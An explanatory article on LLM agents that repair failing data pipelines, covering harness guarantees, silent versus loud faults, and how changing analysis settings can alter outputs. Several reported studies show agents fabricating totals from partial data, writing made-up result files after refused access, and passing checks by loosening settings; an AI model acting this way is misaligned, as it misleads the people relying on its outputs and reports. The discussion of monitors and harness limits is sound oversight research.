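# Error handling and self-correction in LLM agents: what automatic parameter adjustment can and cannot guarantee

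## How an agent repairs its own pipeline, and what a guarantee would be

A self-repairing data pipeline is a chain of data-processing programs in which software, instead of an engineer, responds when one fails. Since about 2025, that software has often included a large language model, which reads the error message and proposes a change to a setting before the failed program runs again.

A data pipeline turns raw data into finished tables in stages. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) defines it as a directed acyclic graph of transformations, meaning stages joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier stage. The paper's running example starts from two tables of New York taxi data, one of trips and one of city zones. One program joins and filters them into table A, and another cleans A to produce table B, which other systems read. Each stage, or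 step, has inputs, a program, parameters and an output that the next step uses. A parameter is a setting that someone can change without rewriting the program, such as the step's memory limit, the version of a software library it loads, or the column it uses to match trips to zones. Some parameters affect only whether and how fast a step runs, while others change its result.

When a program meets a condition it cannot handle, it raises an exception, a named error such as PermissionError that interrupts normal execution. If no other code catches the exception, the program ends and passes the operating system an exit code, which by convention is 0 if the program ended normally and any other number if it failed. However, according to Seqera, the company behind the workflow system Nextflow, a Nextflow pipeline set to ignore failed tasks still returns 0 by default. Programs also write a log, a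 text record, as they run. In a sample log from Red Hat, whose Ansible software automates work on servers, each entry gives a task's name and the time, then a line with "ok" or "failed", the machine and any error message.

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary code around it, called the harness, treats some of that text as requests. The model writes a tool call, such as a request for the last hundred lines of a log. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. The harness can also block a call, repeat it, or check its result.

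### One failed night

Suppose the taxi pipeline runs every night, and one night the joining step crashes. Tagliabue and Greco reproduced a crash of this kind, which occurred in programs using pandas 2.0 (a library for handling tables) after the release of NumPy 2.0 (a numerical library). The step fails because two libraries it depends on are no longer compatible, even though the taxi code itself is fine.

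Ordinary code detects the failure. The step exits with a non-zero code, and the scheduler (the program that starts each step when its inputs are ready) marks it as failed. In the open-source scheduler Airflow, "success" means only that a task finished running without errors, according to Apache Airflow's *Tasks*.

The model and the code around it both help read the log. In Tagliabue and Greco's prototype, the model chooses what to look at, using tools that list failed jobs, return their logs and query tables, and the harness fetches it. Other systems leave the model less choice. *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* (2026) describes a system at the software company SAP in which code finds the log of the most downstream failed job, trims it and sends it to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Apache Airflow's retry feature, described in *Retry policies*, by default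 passes on only the exception's class name and message, cut to a maximum length, so the model doesn't receive any clue that appeared only in an earlier log line.

The model has to name the cause, and here it should conclude that the two library versions are incompatible. That conclusion is still untested, and Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, warn that a model will produce a fluent explanation whether or not the evidence supports it.

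The model also chooses which change to make, within the range the harness allows. It might pin NumPy to an older version or upgrade pandas, either of which is a small edit to the step's declared environment. Eshun and colleagues propose a much narrower range, in a design proposal without measurements. Their planning agent may pick only from a fixed library of repair procedures, and if none applies, it may only write a summary for the engineer on call.

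The harness then runs the step again. In the prototype, it does this on a branch, which is a separate version of the data. The step reads the real production tables, but its output stays on the branch until a merge publishes all the new tables at once. Next, a verifier checks the output. The verifier is a function, written by the pipeline's owner, that takes the branch and returns true or false.

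Code again decides what happens next. If the verifier returns true, the harness can merge the tables and let the pipeline continue. If it returns false, the harness can let the model try again, or stop and escalate the failure to a person. Designs differ in how much a person does before escalation. In *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025), an engineer prompts the agent, writes the verifier and supervises the merge. Eshun and colleagues add an approval gate between choosing a change and making it, which low-risk actions pass automatically. They also store each episode for use in later diagnoses.

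### From fixed retries to write access

Automatic repair is older than language models. Its simplest form is the retry. Airflow, for example, reruns a failed task a set number of times after a set delay. An optional setting lengthens the delay with each attempt, which gives an overloaded server time to recover. Each retry runs the task from the beginning, according to Astronomer, a company built around Airflow. This can fix a dropped connection but not a wrong password. In the proposal behind Airflow's newer retry rules, a developer who signs as kaxilnaik (2026) complains about these useless retries and about bad timing. In one example, a web service specifies a 60-second wait, but Airflow either retries too early or waits its default five minutes.

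Hand-written rules made the response depend on the error. In 2016 Nextflow let users specify that a step should request 1 GB of memory times the attempt number (1 GB, then 2, then 3) and retry only on exit code 140, which one cluster scheduler returns when a job exceeds the resources it requested. Pipelines from nf-core, a community collection for Nextflow, do something similar by default for code 104 and codes 130 to 145, many of which indicate a lack of memory, according to nf-core's *Processes are retrying*. These rules adjust parameters automatically without a model. Netflix wrote rules for error text in its Pensive system, which the trade publication The Stack described in January 2022. Pensive compares the logs of failed jobs with a curated set of text patterns to separate platform faults from user mistakes and temporary errors from persistent ones. The scheduler retries the temporary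 ones. Machine learning proposed patterns for errors that no rule covered, and engineers classified them.

Research on language models took a different approach to repair, in which models revise their own output. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites two forerunners from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues). In Self-Refine, one model alternates between criticising a draft and rewriting it, while in Reflexion a model revises its behaviour from one trial to the next. Experiments are needed to show whether such revision leads to correct answers.

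Many models used in pipelines still only suggest fixes. With SAP's system and Red Hat's, an engineer has to apply them. Agents that can make changes themselves are more recent, and their makers restrict what they can do. Databricks, a data-platform company, announced one in June 2026. *Introducing Genie ZeroOps*, the vendor's own account by Aslam, Kats and colleagues, describes an agent that traces a failure to its cause, writes a fix and tests it on a clone of production data, with nothing reaching production until the user approves.

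### Guarantees and success rates

An engineer can't predict what a language model will do by reading it, as they can with Nextflow's memory rule, so a guarantee for an agent must hold whatever the model writes. Let $m$ stand for everything the model outputs during a repair, and $R(m)$ for the run that results when the harness acts on it. A property $P$ is a guarantee if $P(R(m))$ is true for every possible $m$, however mistaken or adversarial. This assumes that the harness works as written and that the model cannot bypass it.

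A success rate is the share of a sample of tasks on which a particular model succeeded.

Jiang and colleagues' experiment includes both a guarantee and a measured success rate. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that code can check, such as an exact word count, reported every remaining violation after each draft, and allowed at most eight revisions. The limit of eight held for every model because the harness imposed it. The success rate, averaged over three families of task, ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has released stronger models since, and a stronger model can raise the success rate but doesn't affect the limit.

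GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% on one family of about 480 cases, but a perfect score doesn't guarantee that it will never fail. When $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is about $3/n$, which here is roughly 0.6%, or one case in 160. This bound applies only to new cases that resemble the tested ones, and a fault nobody has seen before may well not resemble them.

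Some controls that look like guarantees combine a rule enforced by code with a judgment made by a model. In Eshun and colleagues' sample policy, an agent may refill a section of a table only with one person's approval and a diagnosis confidence of at least 0.8. Code enforces the threshold, but the model makes the diagnosis. A confidence threshold can let a wrong answer through, as a calibration run in Airflow's documentation shows. The model in that run sorted errors into categories. Its correct answers had confidence values of 0.89 and above, and its wrong ones mostly fell between 0.47 and 0.69, but one wrong answer had a confidence of 0.90. That answer was "permanent", the category that ends the task and discards its remaining retries.

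### Four properties one might want

**The loop stops.** A counter in the harness is enough. Airflow lets a model choose between retrying and giving up, but the task's own settings cap the attempts: with three retries allowed, no answer from the model can produce a fifth attempt. Time is harder to bound than attempts. Leaving aside time spent in queues, the total is at most

$$T \le (r+1)(E+L) + rD$$

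where $r$ is the number of retries, $E$ the time limit on one execution, $L$ the limit on the call to the model and $D$ the longest delay between attempts. With three retries, a one-hour execution limit, 30 seconds for the model and delays of five minutes, a task is over within 4 hours and 17 minutes. Under Airflow's LLMRetryPolicy, however, $D$ has no value. The scheduler uses any positive delay the model suggests, with no upper limit, so a model that suggested 31,536,000 seconds would park the job for a year. Airflow's ClassifierRetryPolicy avoids this: the model only names a category, and settings written by people fix the delay. $L$ can slip as well. If the connection lists three models to try in turn, a 30-second limit can stretch to 90 seconds, or to 270 with some vendors' software.

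A retry counter also limits an agent only if the agent cannot reset it. Astronomer notes that clearing a task, the usual way to rerun it by hand, restores its full number of retries. An agent with permission to clear tasks could therefore keep retrying indefinitely. Airflow's retry model has no tools, so it cannot clear tasks.

**The agent stays within permitted changes.** The harness refuses any requested action that isn't on a list of permitted ones. Under Eshun and colleagues' sample policy, an agent may rerun a task without asking, up to five times a day per pipeline, but only a person may alter a table's column structure. The list needs to limit values as well as actions, because an agent that can set a step's memory with no maximum can starve every other job on the cluster of memory. Tagliabue and Greco instead let their agent write any code, but run it in isolated processes without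 internet access and keep its output on a branch. Both approaches guarantee limits on what the agent can affect, but a permitted change can still be bad.

**The output passes a stated check.** The harness blocks publication of any table that fails the check. This guarantee is conditional because code can keep a failing table out of production but cannot make the agent produce a passing one. In Tagliabue and Greco's prototype, a sample run with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved the logs, created debugging branches and specified changes to the environment. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini failed, but without disrupting the lakehouse, the store that holds the production tables. Both companies have since released stronger models. The prototype shows that the approach is feasible but provides no success rates. The protection doesn't depend on the success rate, but it does require the owner to keep the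 check where the agent cannot edit it.

**The output is correct.** The harness can guarantee that it publishes only outputs the check accepts. This guarantees correctness only if every output the check accepts is correct, which depends on how much the check covers.

In Jiang and colleagues' writing tasks the two sets are the same, because the rules that test a draft also define success. A table of last night's taxi trips has no such definition. Suppose the data supplier renames the column that holds each trip's pick-up zone, the joining step crashes, and the agent repairs it by joining on the drop-off zone instead. Every trip still matches a zone, and the table has the right columns and number of rows. It therefore passes a check on those two properties, and the harness publishes it with the wrong totals by pick-up district.

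Tagliabue and Greco ask whether agents can push silent bugs to production and answer that they cannot, or at least no more than humans can. Their mechanism supports only the weaker claim that agents cannot push bugs that the verifier tests for. An owner who thought to compare each district's total with the previous week's would probably catch the swapped zones, but would still have to anticipate other mistakes to test for them.

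## Loud and silent faults: what an error log can report

The repair in the taxi pipeline began only because the joining step crashed. A crash is a loud fault, meaning that it produces an explicit signal such as an exception, an error message or a non-zero exit code. A silent fault leaves a normal-looking result and no error signal. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples from data work, including a query that runs without an error but groups by the wrong column and one that omits a necessary filter. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) addresses silent failures in web services.

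A fault is loud only if somebody wrote a check for it. An operating system checks permissions when a program opens a file, so a missing permission produces an error, but no database checks that a query groups by the column the user had in mind. An error log can therefore contain only conditions that a programmer anticipated and decided to treat as errors.

Exit codes reveal even fewer faults. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 156 commands that ask the user a question before acting. They closed the input so that no answer could arrive, as seven of the eight agent harnesses they examined do when no terminal is attached. Eighteen commands returned exit code 0 without performing the requested action, including a Docker command for clearing unused data that removed nothing. The team also replayed commands from public agent runs and found six that printed a failure but returned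 0, because the command line piped their output to another program, whose exit code replaced theirs. A scheduler that checks only the exit code would miss these failures, even though they appear in the output.

An agent that meets a fault has to notice it, change course, and recover, which means reaching the right result. It can do some of these without the others. An agent may notice an expired password but have no way to replace it. It may try something different without recognising that anything was wrong, or recover without noticing the fault if the wrong value doesn't affect the result.

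### Four cases near the boundary

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive whose date search returned at most 20 documents. The archive held 4,772 documents for 1920, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". The search had worked as designed, so there was no error to log.

Jeffries then gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same search results in two wordings, the original and one that gave the full count and said the list was incomplete. On questions of this type, 62% of answers made an unsupported claim under the original wording, and none did under the new one. Having a second model check the answers did not remove the need for the new wording. Across this and two similar kinds of omission, the checking models accepted prepared false answers in all 90 judgments with the original wording and in none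 of the 90 with the new one. The makers of all three models have since released stronger ones. A stronger model might doubt a total of exactly 20, but it can't work out the real count from that output.

**A stale cached value.** *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) mentions a cache (a store of saved copies) that returns an outdated value of the correct type. Suppose the taxi pipeline reads last month's copy of the zone table, and the city has since redrawn two zones. Every row was right when the cache saved it, so the types, ranges and row count all look normal. The copy's date is the evidence of the fault. If the tool returns that date with the data, one line of code can compare it with today's. If it doesn't, someone reading the table will find nothing wrong.

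Most of the experiments below inject faults that conflict with common sense or with something the agent has already read, so they provide little evidence about silent faults that conflict with nothing the agent can see.

A query for last night's trips from a remote zone may return no rows because nobody took a taxi there, or because the filter misspells the zone's name. The empty table looks the same in both cases, so an agent can accept a false empty result or try to repair a true one. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) reports the second mistake. When a program correctly printed nothing, the tool returned the message "Code executed successfully with no output", and models took "no output" as a sign of trouble and ran the code again. A count of the rows read before filtering would help, because it would distinguish a query that read 90,000 trips and kept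 none from one that read none.

When a log is long, a model may miss a warning in it. *LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) collected 35 logs of real failures from GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software. The median log had about 5,000 lines. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini, all since superseded, each diagnosed the failures from a single prompt. Their average score was 0.353 out of 1 with the full log and 0.670 with the best filter, which kept the lines around failure-related words and used a shorter extract if the result was still too long. The models did worse than with the full log when one tool cut the logs to about 800 tokens (word fragments) on average. They scored 0.249 and gave confident wrong diagnoses in 13% of cases. Search tools closed most of the gap between full and shortened logs. With them, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.688 when it started from the full log and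 0.749 when it started from the best summary.

Searching helps only if the text is still there. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of operating-system activity. The agent's harness cut off the end of 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before the model received them. Among the shortened results, a list near the front reached the model in 99.3% of calls and a list near the back in 4.7%. When the agent had another route to the answer, it still found the culprit in all 15 runs but made 28% more tool calls. In a replay of a production record where the evidence appeared in only one place, it failed in all five runs with shortened results and in three of six with complete results.

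A repair agent may also miss a warning because warnings don't normally change the exit code. If the cleaning step logs that it skipped 40,000 unreadable rows and then exits with 0, nothing prompts the agent or a person to open the log.

### How often agents notice

Kraishan measured separately whether agents noticed a fault, changed course and recovered. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test in which agents operate simulated systems such as a file store, a trading account or a travel-booking service. In each faulty trial, one tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally. Three of the four types of injected fault were loud: a timeout, a tool that had disappeared, and a parameter that seemed to have been renamed, so that the call failed with an unknown-argument error. The fourth, silent corruption, returned a value of the right type and shape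 but with the wrong content. It changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

Six models ran 1,920 trials, including trials without a fault. The models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which writes out a deliberation before it acts, and a non-reasoning model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Their makers have all since released stronger models. Another model read what the agent wrote after the critical call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched Kraishan's on 86% of the trials both coded.

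Agents treated 91.3% of the loud faults and 58.8% of the silent corruptions as problems. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. The three loud faults all produced an error message, and their rates were within one percentage point of each other, although one calls for a retry, another for a new plan and the third for a corrected argument.

The false alarms suggest that 58.8% overstates how many corruptions the agents recognised. Suppose an agent that misses a fault still reports a problem at the usual false-alarm rate $b$. If the observed rate is $p$, the share of faults it really noticed is

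$$d = \frac{p-b}{1-b}$$

With $b = 0.268$, this gives 88% for loud faults and 44% for silent ones. The assumption is crude, but the correction lowers the figure for silent faults far more than the figure for loud ones.

Across 450 matched pairs of trials, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. Qwen3 accounts for much of the gap in noticing, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Results from three pairs of older models can't establish a general rule about reasoning, but they are a reason not to choose a reasoning model in the expectation that it will notice more faults.

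To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated system with its state after a fault-free run by the same model. Agents vary from run to run, so the baseline is how often two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state, which was only 63.3% of the time. Match rates were close to this baseline for silent corruption (60.4%), timeouts (59.6%) and renamed parameters (59.2%), so the mismatches in those trials can't all be attributed to the faults. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

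The result for corruption is less reassuring than it looks. A trial can count as a recovery even if the agent reads a wrong account balance and passes it on to the user, because the account itself is unchanged. In a data pipeline, the value passed on is the output, so the same mistake would make the output wrong.

Asking agents to be careful helped in one benchmark but not in another. Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and their detection of silent corruption went from 60.6% to 59.6%. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark of 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks that combines explicit and implicit failures with temporary and permanent ones. Its implicit failures are silent faults that a reader could catch by common sense, such as a negative stock count or the weather for the wrong city. The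 team tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7 and three Qwen models. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini completed 71% of fault-free tasks and 7% of tasks with a temporary silent fault. A prompt that warned of failures raised the second figure to 43%.

The ToolMaze prompt was more specific than Kraishan's, with instructions to look for missing fields, implausible values and wrong types, and to stop and report if no route remained. The faults were also easier to spot, since a negative price is more obviously wrong than one that is 30% too high. Even with the warning, models handled explicit faults much better than implicit ones. For temporary failures, they found a valid response (retrying, taking another route, or stopping when none existed) in 81% of explicit cases and 28% of implicit ones. For permanent failures, the figures were 38% and 18%.

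Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery. This is only a rough estimate because the six models come from just four makers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since the test. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) later tested two DeepSeek V4 and two Qwen 3.7 models, with extended reasoning switched off, on 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. Without added help, the models completed 10.9% of the tasks.

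### What agents do with partial data

Kraishan's measure could miss a wrong answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded the answers directly in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, gives an agent eight tools that work on real files with real permissions, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of its 30 multi-step tasks has a known correct answer and an alternative path if the first one fails.

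The testbed injects nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are temporary, and each retry has a 50% chance of success. The other six persist, so the agent must find another source or report that it couldn't get the data. The four agents were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Meta and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Together the agents made 2,100 runs with a planned fault, and Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the truth. Each answer counted as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. A fabricated answer asserted a wrong or unsupported value, while an honest failure reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

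Correct recovery ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4, and fabrication from 26% down to 6% for the same two models. The two rates don't always move together. Claude Haiku recovered in 63% of runs, nearly as often as DeepSeek, but fabricated in 19%, more than three times as often. The type of fault made an even larger difference than the model:

| Injected fault | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
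|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Partial result | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Non-zero exit code | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Not found | 11.1 | 30.3 | 58.6 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

In one run with a partial result, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the total revenue across all rows, when the true total was $48,750. The 38.3% is probably an underestimate for cases like this, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, it changed nothing, for example because the query returned only one row.

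Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first arrives, without retrying or flagging it, and bases its answer on it. They contrast this with another explanation, that agents retry repeatedly, run short of steps and then fabricate something. Among runs with a persistent fault, 20.7% ended in fabrication when the agent repeated a visibly failing call at most once, compared with 7.0% when it did so three or more times. Of the runs with three or more repeats, 82.2% ended in honest failure.

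These numbers are evidence against the idea that agents fabricate because of repeated retries, but they don't show that retrying prevents fabrication. The published rates imply that about 93% of the fabricated answers came from runs with at most one repeat, but those runs made up 86% of the total. Partial results also never produce a visible failure, so every run with that fault falls into the low-retry group, and repeating the call would have returned partial data again. When access was refused, which the agent could see, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% regardless of the number of retries.

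A second experiment, which kept the tasks and the faulty call the same and changed only what the call returned, supports silent ingestion more directly. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, in 19.8% after a well-formed but empty one, and in 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the message. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 37% to 33%, so a weak model may fabricate even when the fault is loud.

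When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% after partial results. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice less, but the two studies made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues tested the same agents with and without written reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared separately trained variants and judged them by what they wrote after one call rather than by their final answer. Both results are possible if some written reasoning helps an agent catch bad data but longer deliberation doesn't help further. Neither experiment tests this directly.

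Instructing the agents never to fabricate reduced fabrication after a permission error, which is a loud fault, from 15% to 6%. After partial results, a silent fault, the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats its data as complete has no indication that the instruction applies.

The team also added a monitor, which combines a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with checks in ordinary code. After the first error in a run, the model reviews each later step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, the code checks whether the answer's main values appear in the tool outputs and recomputes any sums, averages or counts from the rows the agent retrieved. The model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If any check fails, the agent may revise its answer once.

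Across all faults, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama models improved most, while Claude Haiku's correct answers fell by 5.7 points and its fabricated ones by 6.9. When the agent received partial results, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and with the code checks alone it did not fall at all, because a sum over half the rows is consistent with the half that the agent received.

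### The same error text, delivered differently

Loud faults are easier to notice, but an agent's response to one also depends on how the error message is presented. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this on 13 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Normally the harness places an error in a tool message, right after the failed call. In one variant, the researchers removed the failed call and restated it, with the same error text, in a note at the end of the user's request.

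After a temporary error in the normal position, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in none of 60 conversations without the note and in all 60 with it. But the note also encouraged useless retries. When no retry could succeed, Qwen3-8B always stopped with the normal message but stopped in only 60% of conversations with the note. Adding a sentence identifying the error as temporary, fixable or final solved this for the Qwen models. Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool in all 60 conversations, even after the words "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 when the note came in a new user message after the failed call.

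Woo and colleagues then built software that recognises errors by their text and adds such a note automatically. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, it raised success by 14.2 points for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. The software can act only on messages it recognises. Its advice was right for 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and wrong for 3.9%, and it gave none for the rest.

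A small test with a coding agent shows how a loud fault can become silent. The agent had to fetch data from a service that always refused access, so any results file had to be made up. Without the added note, the agent wrote such a file in five of 12 runs with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. With the note, it wrote none and reported the refusal every time. In the five bad runs, the agent received a clear error but left a normal-looking file for anyone downstream. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) found models turning errors into plausible reports in a personal assistant in daily use.

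### When the error log is the only trigger

In the experiments with injected faults, the agent was already running and read what its tools returned. A repair agent that starts only when a step fails can't notice a silent fault, however good its model is, because it isn't running when the fault occurs. If a share $s$ of a pipeline's faults are silent, and the agent recovers from a share $r$ of the loud ones, it recovers from $(1-s)r$ of all faults. With a quarter of faults silent, an agent that repairs 90% of crashes recovers from 67.5% of all faults. A perfect one recovers from 75%, because the silent quarter produce wrong tables without triggering an alert.

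The monitor in RetryRealistic also began its step-by-step review only after an error, and it never acted in 224 of its 324 runs with partial results.

Developers can make silent faults detectable. The archive's search tool can print the full number of matches, the taxi pipeline can stop if its zone table is more than a day old, and a scheduler can treat a warning about skipped rows as a failure. But such rules can raise false alarms. For example, a rule that stops the pipeline at every empty table will also stop it on nights with no taxi trips.

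Some silent faults eventually cause a crash, but often in a later step. Suppose the trips table arrives with half its rows missing, leaving one small district with no trips. The cleaning step finishes normally, but a report that divides each district's revenue by its number of trips then fails with a division by zero. The agent receives the report's log, particularly in a design like SAP's, which selects the failed job furthest downstream. That log contains an accurate error message but nothing about missing rows. The obvious repair, skipping districts without trips, lets the report finish with exit code 0 and removes the only sign that half the data was missing.

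## Parameters that affect resources and parameters that affect results

An agent that skips the districts without trips changes what the revenue report contains. If the same report had crashed for lack of memory, the agent could have doubled the memory limit and produced the report its author intended. In both cases the agent reads a log, changes a setting and reruns the step, but the memory repair is safer because it changes the resources available to the step, not the report's contents.

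A resource parameter, such as a memory limit or processor count, is meant to affect whether and how fast a step runs, but not its output. An analysis parameter can change the output, such as a filter threshold, a text encoding or a join key (the column used to match rows in two tables).

Let $f(x, a, r)$ be the output of a step that finishes, given input $x$, analysis parameters $a$ and resource parameters $r$. A setting is purely a resource parameter if

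$$f(x, a, r) = f(x, a, r')$$

for any two values $r$ and $r'$ that let the step finish. Suppose the harness lets the model change $r$ and nothing else. Whatever the model writes, a run that finishes then produces the output defined by the owner's own analysis settings. The output may still be wrong, because the owner chose a bad filter or the input was faulty, but the repair adds no error of its own.

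There is no such guarantee when an agent is allowed to change $a$. The step may finish with exit code 0 for several values of $a$ and produce a different output for each. A loop that stops at the first value that lets the step finish also tends to end on permissive settings, because a looser tolerance or a filter that drops difficult rows leaves fewer ways to fail.

Forbidding agents to change analysis parameters would be too strict, because those parameters sometimes cause the failure. If a supplier renames a column, for example, the join key has to change. But a successful rerun is poor evidence that the new join key is correct, although it is good evidence that a memory problem has been fixed.

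### Where the line is hard to draw

The same setting can be a resource parameter in one program and an analysis parameter in another. Memory is usually the clearest example of a resource parameter, but a step that loads as many rows as fit in memory and estimates an average from them can give a different average when it has more memory.

Batch size, the number of rows a program handles at once, doesn't change the result of a step that converts each price separately, but it can change the result of a step that removes duplicates within each batch, because two copies of a row survive if they fall into different batches. It can also change the last digits of a sum, because it changes how the numbers are grouped when they are added. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so in standard double-precision arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)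 gives 0.6. That difference rarely matters, but a check for exact equality would fail.

A longer timeout is harmless if the step either completes its work or fails. However, some route planners return the best route found when time runs out, and some data collectors continue with whichever sources have responded. In those programs, the timeout partly determines the result.

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. Changing it usually changes the output, so it is an analysis parameter, even though no seed is more correct than another. Changing the seed once for a reason unrelated to the result does little harm, but if an agent keeps changing it until it gets a favorable result, that result is no longer a fair sample.

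A retry can change the output even if every parameter stays the same. Suppose a step appends 1,000 rows to a table, and the connection breaks after the database saves them but before it confirms the save. The step reports a failure, the harness runs it again, and the table now has 2,000 new rows. A step is idempotent if running it twice leaves the same state as running it once. The number of retries is a resource parameter only for idempotent steps. The owner can make this step idempotent by having it replace any rows saved by an earlier attempt instead of appending to them.

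"Skip bad rows" filters out whatever the program couldn't read, although it looks like a reliability setting. Unreadable rows often have a common cause, such as one shop's software or a comma in a street name, so the remaining rows aren't a random sample.

The last case, a convergence tolerance, matters most for scientific computing. Many programs improve an estimate step by step and stop when it changes by less than the tolerance. Suppose the right answer is 100, the first estimate is 0, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. With a tolerance of 1, the program stops after 23 steps at 91.1. With a tolerance of 0.01, it stops after 67 steps at 99.9. Both runs report convergence, so an agent that loosens the tolerance to avoid a time limit gets a less accurate answer without any error to signal it. The maximum number of steps affects the result only if the program returns its latest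 estimate when it reaches the maximum. If the program raises an error instead, increasing the maximum only gives the calculation more time.

An owner who is unsure how to classify a setting can run the step with two values that both work and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ meaningfully, the setting is an analysis parameter. Matching outputs are weaker evidence that it affects only resources, since another input might reveal a difference, so it is safer to treat an unfamiliar setting as an analysis parameter.

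### A price file in the wrong encoding

Suppose a supplier sends 1,000 prices in euros every night as a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between its columns. The price starts with a euro sign in 100 of the rows. The pipeline reads the file as UTF-8, the most common text encoding (a scheme for representing characters as bytes). It removes any euro signs, converts the prices to numbers and adds them up. If the 900 prices without a sign are €20 each and the 100 with a sign are €50 each, the total is €23,000.

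One night the supplier's new software saves the file in Windows-1252, an older encoding that stores the euro sign as the single byte 0x80. No UTF-8 character can begin with that byte, so the step fails loudly, with an error that gives the byte and its position.

The agent switches the encoding to Latin-1 and reruns the step. Latin-1 assigns a character to each of the 256 possible bytes, so reading a file as Latin-1 never raises a decoding error, even if the file isn't text. The byte 0x80 becomes an invisible control character. The pipeline then searches for euro signs to remove, finds none, and tries to convert a control character followed by "50.00" into a number.

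This pipeline uses a lenient conversion, a pandas option that replaces unreadable text with a missing value instead of stopping with an error, as a strict conversion would. By default, pandas leaves missing values out of a sum, so the step finishes normally with a total of €18,000.

| Repair | Rows | Missing prices | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read as Latin-1 | 1,000 | 100 | €18,000 |
| Keep UTF-8, skip unreadable rows | 900 | 0 | €18,000 |
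| Keep UTF-8, drop unreadable bytes | 1,000 | 0 | €23,000 |
| Read as Windows-1252 | 1,000 | 0 | €23,000 |

All four repairs end the error. The Latin-1 repair loses 10% of the prices but 22% of the total, because the missing prices are the high ones. It also lowers the average price from €23 to €20, and a row count would not detect any of this. Dropping unreadable bytes gives the right total by luck, since the only byte lost from each price is one the pipeline would have removed anyway. In a column of names, the same repair would turn "Café" into "Caf".

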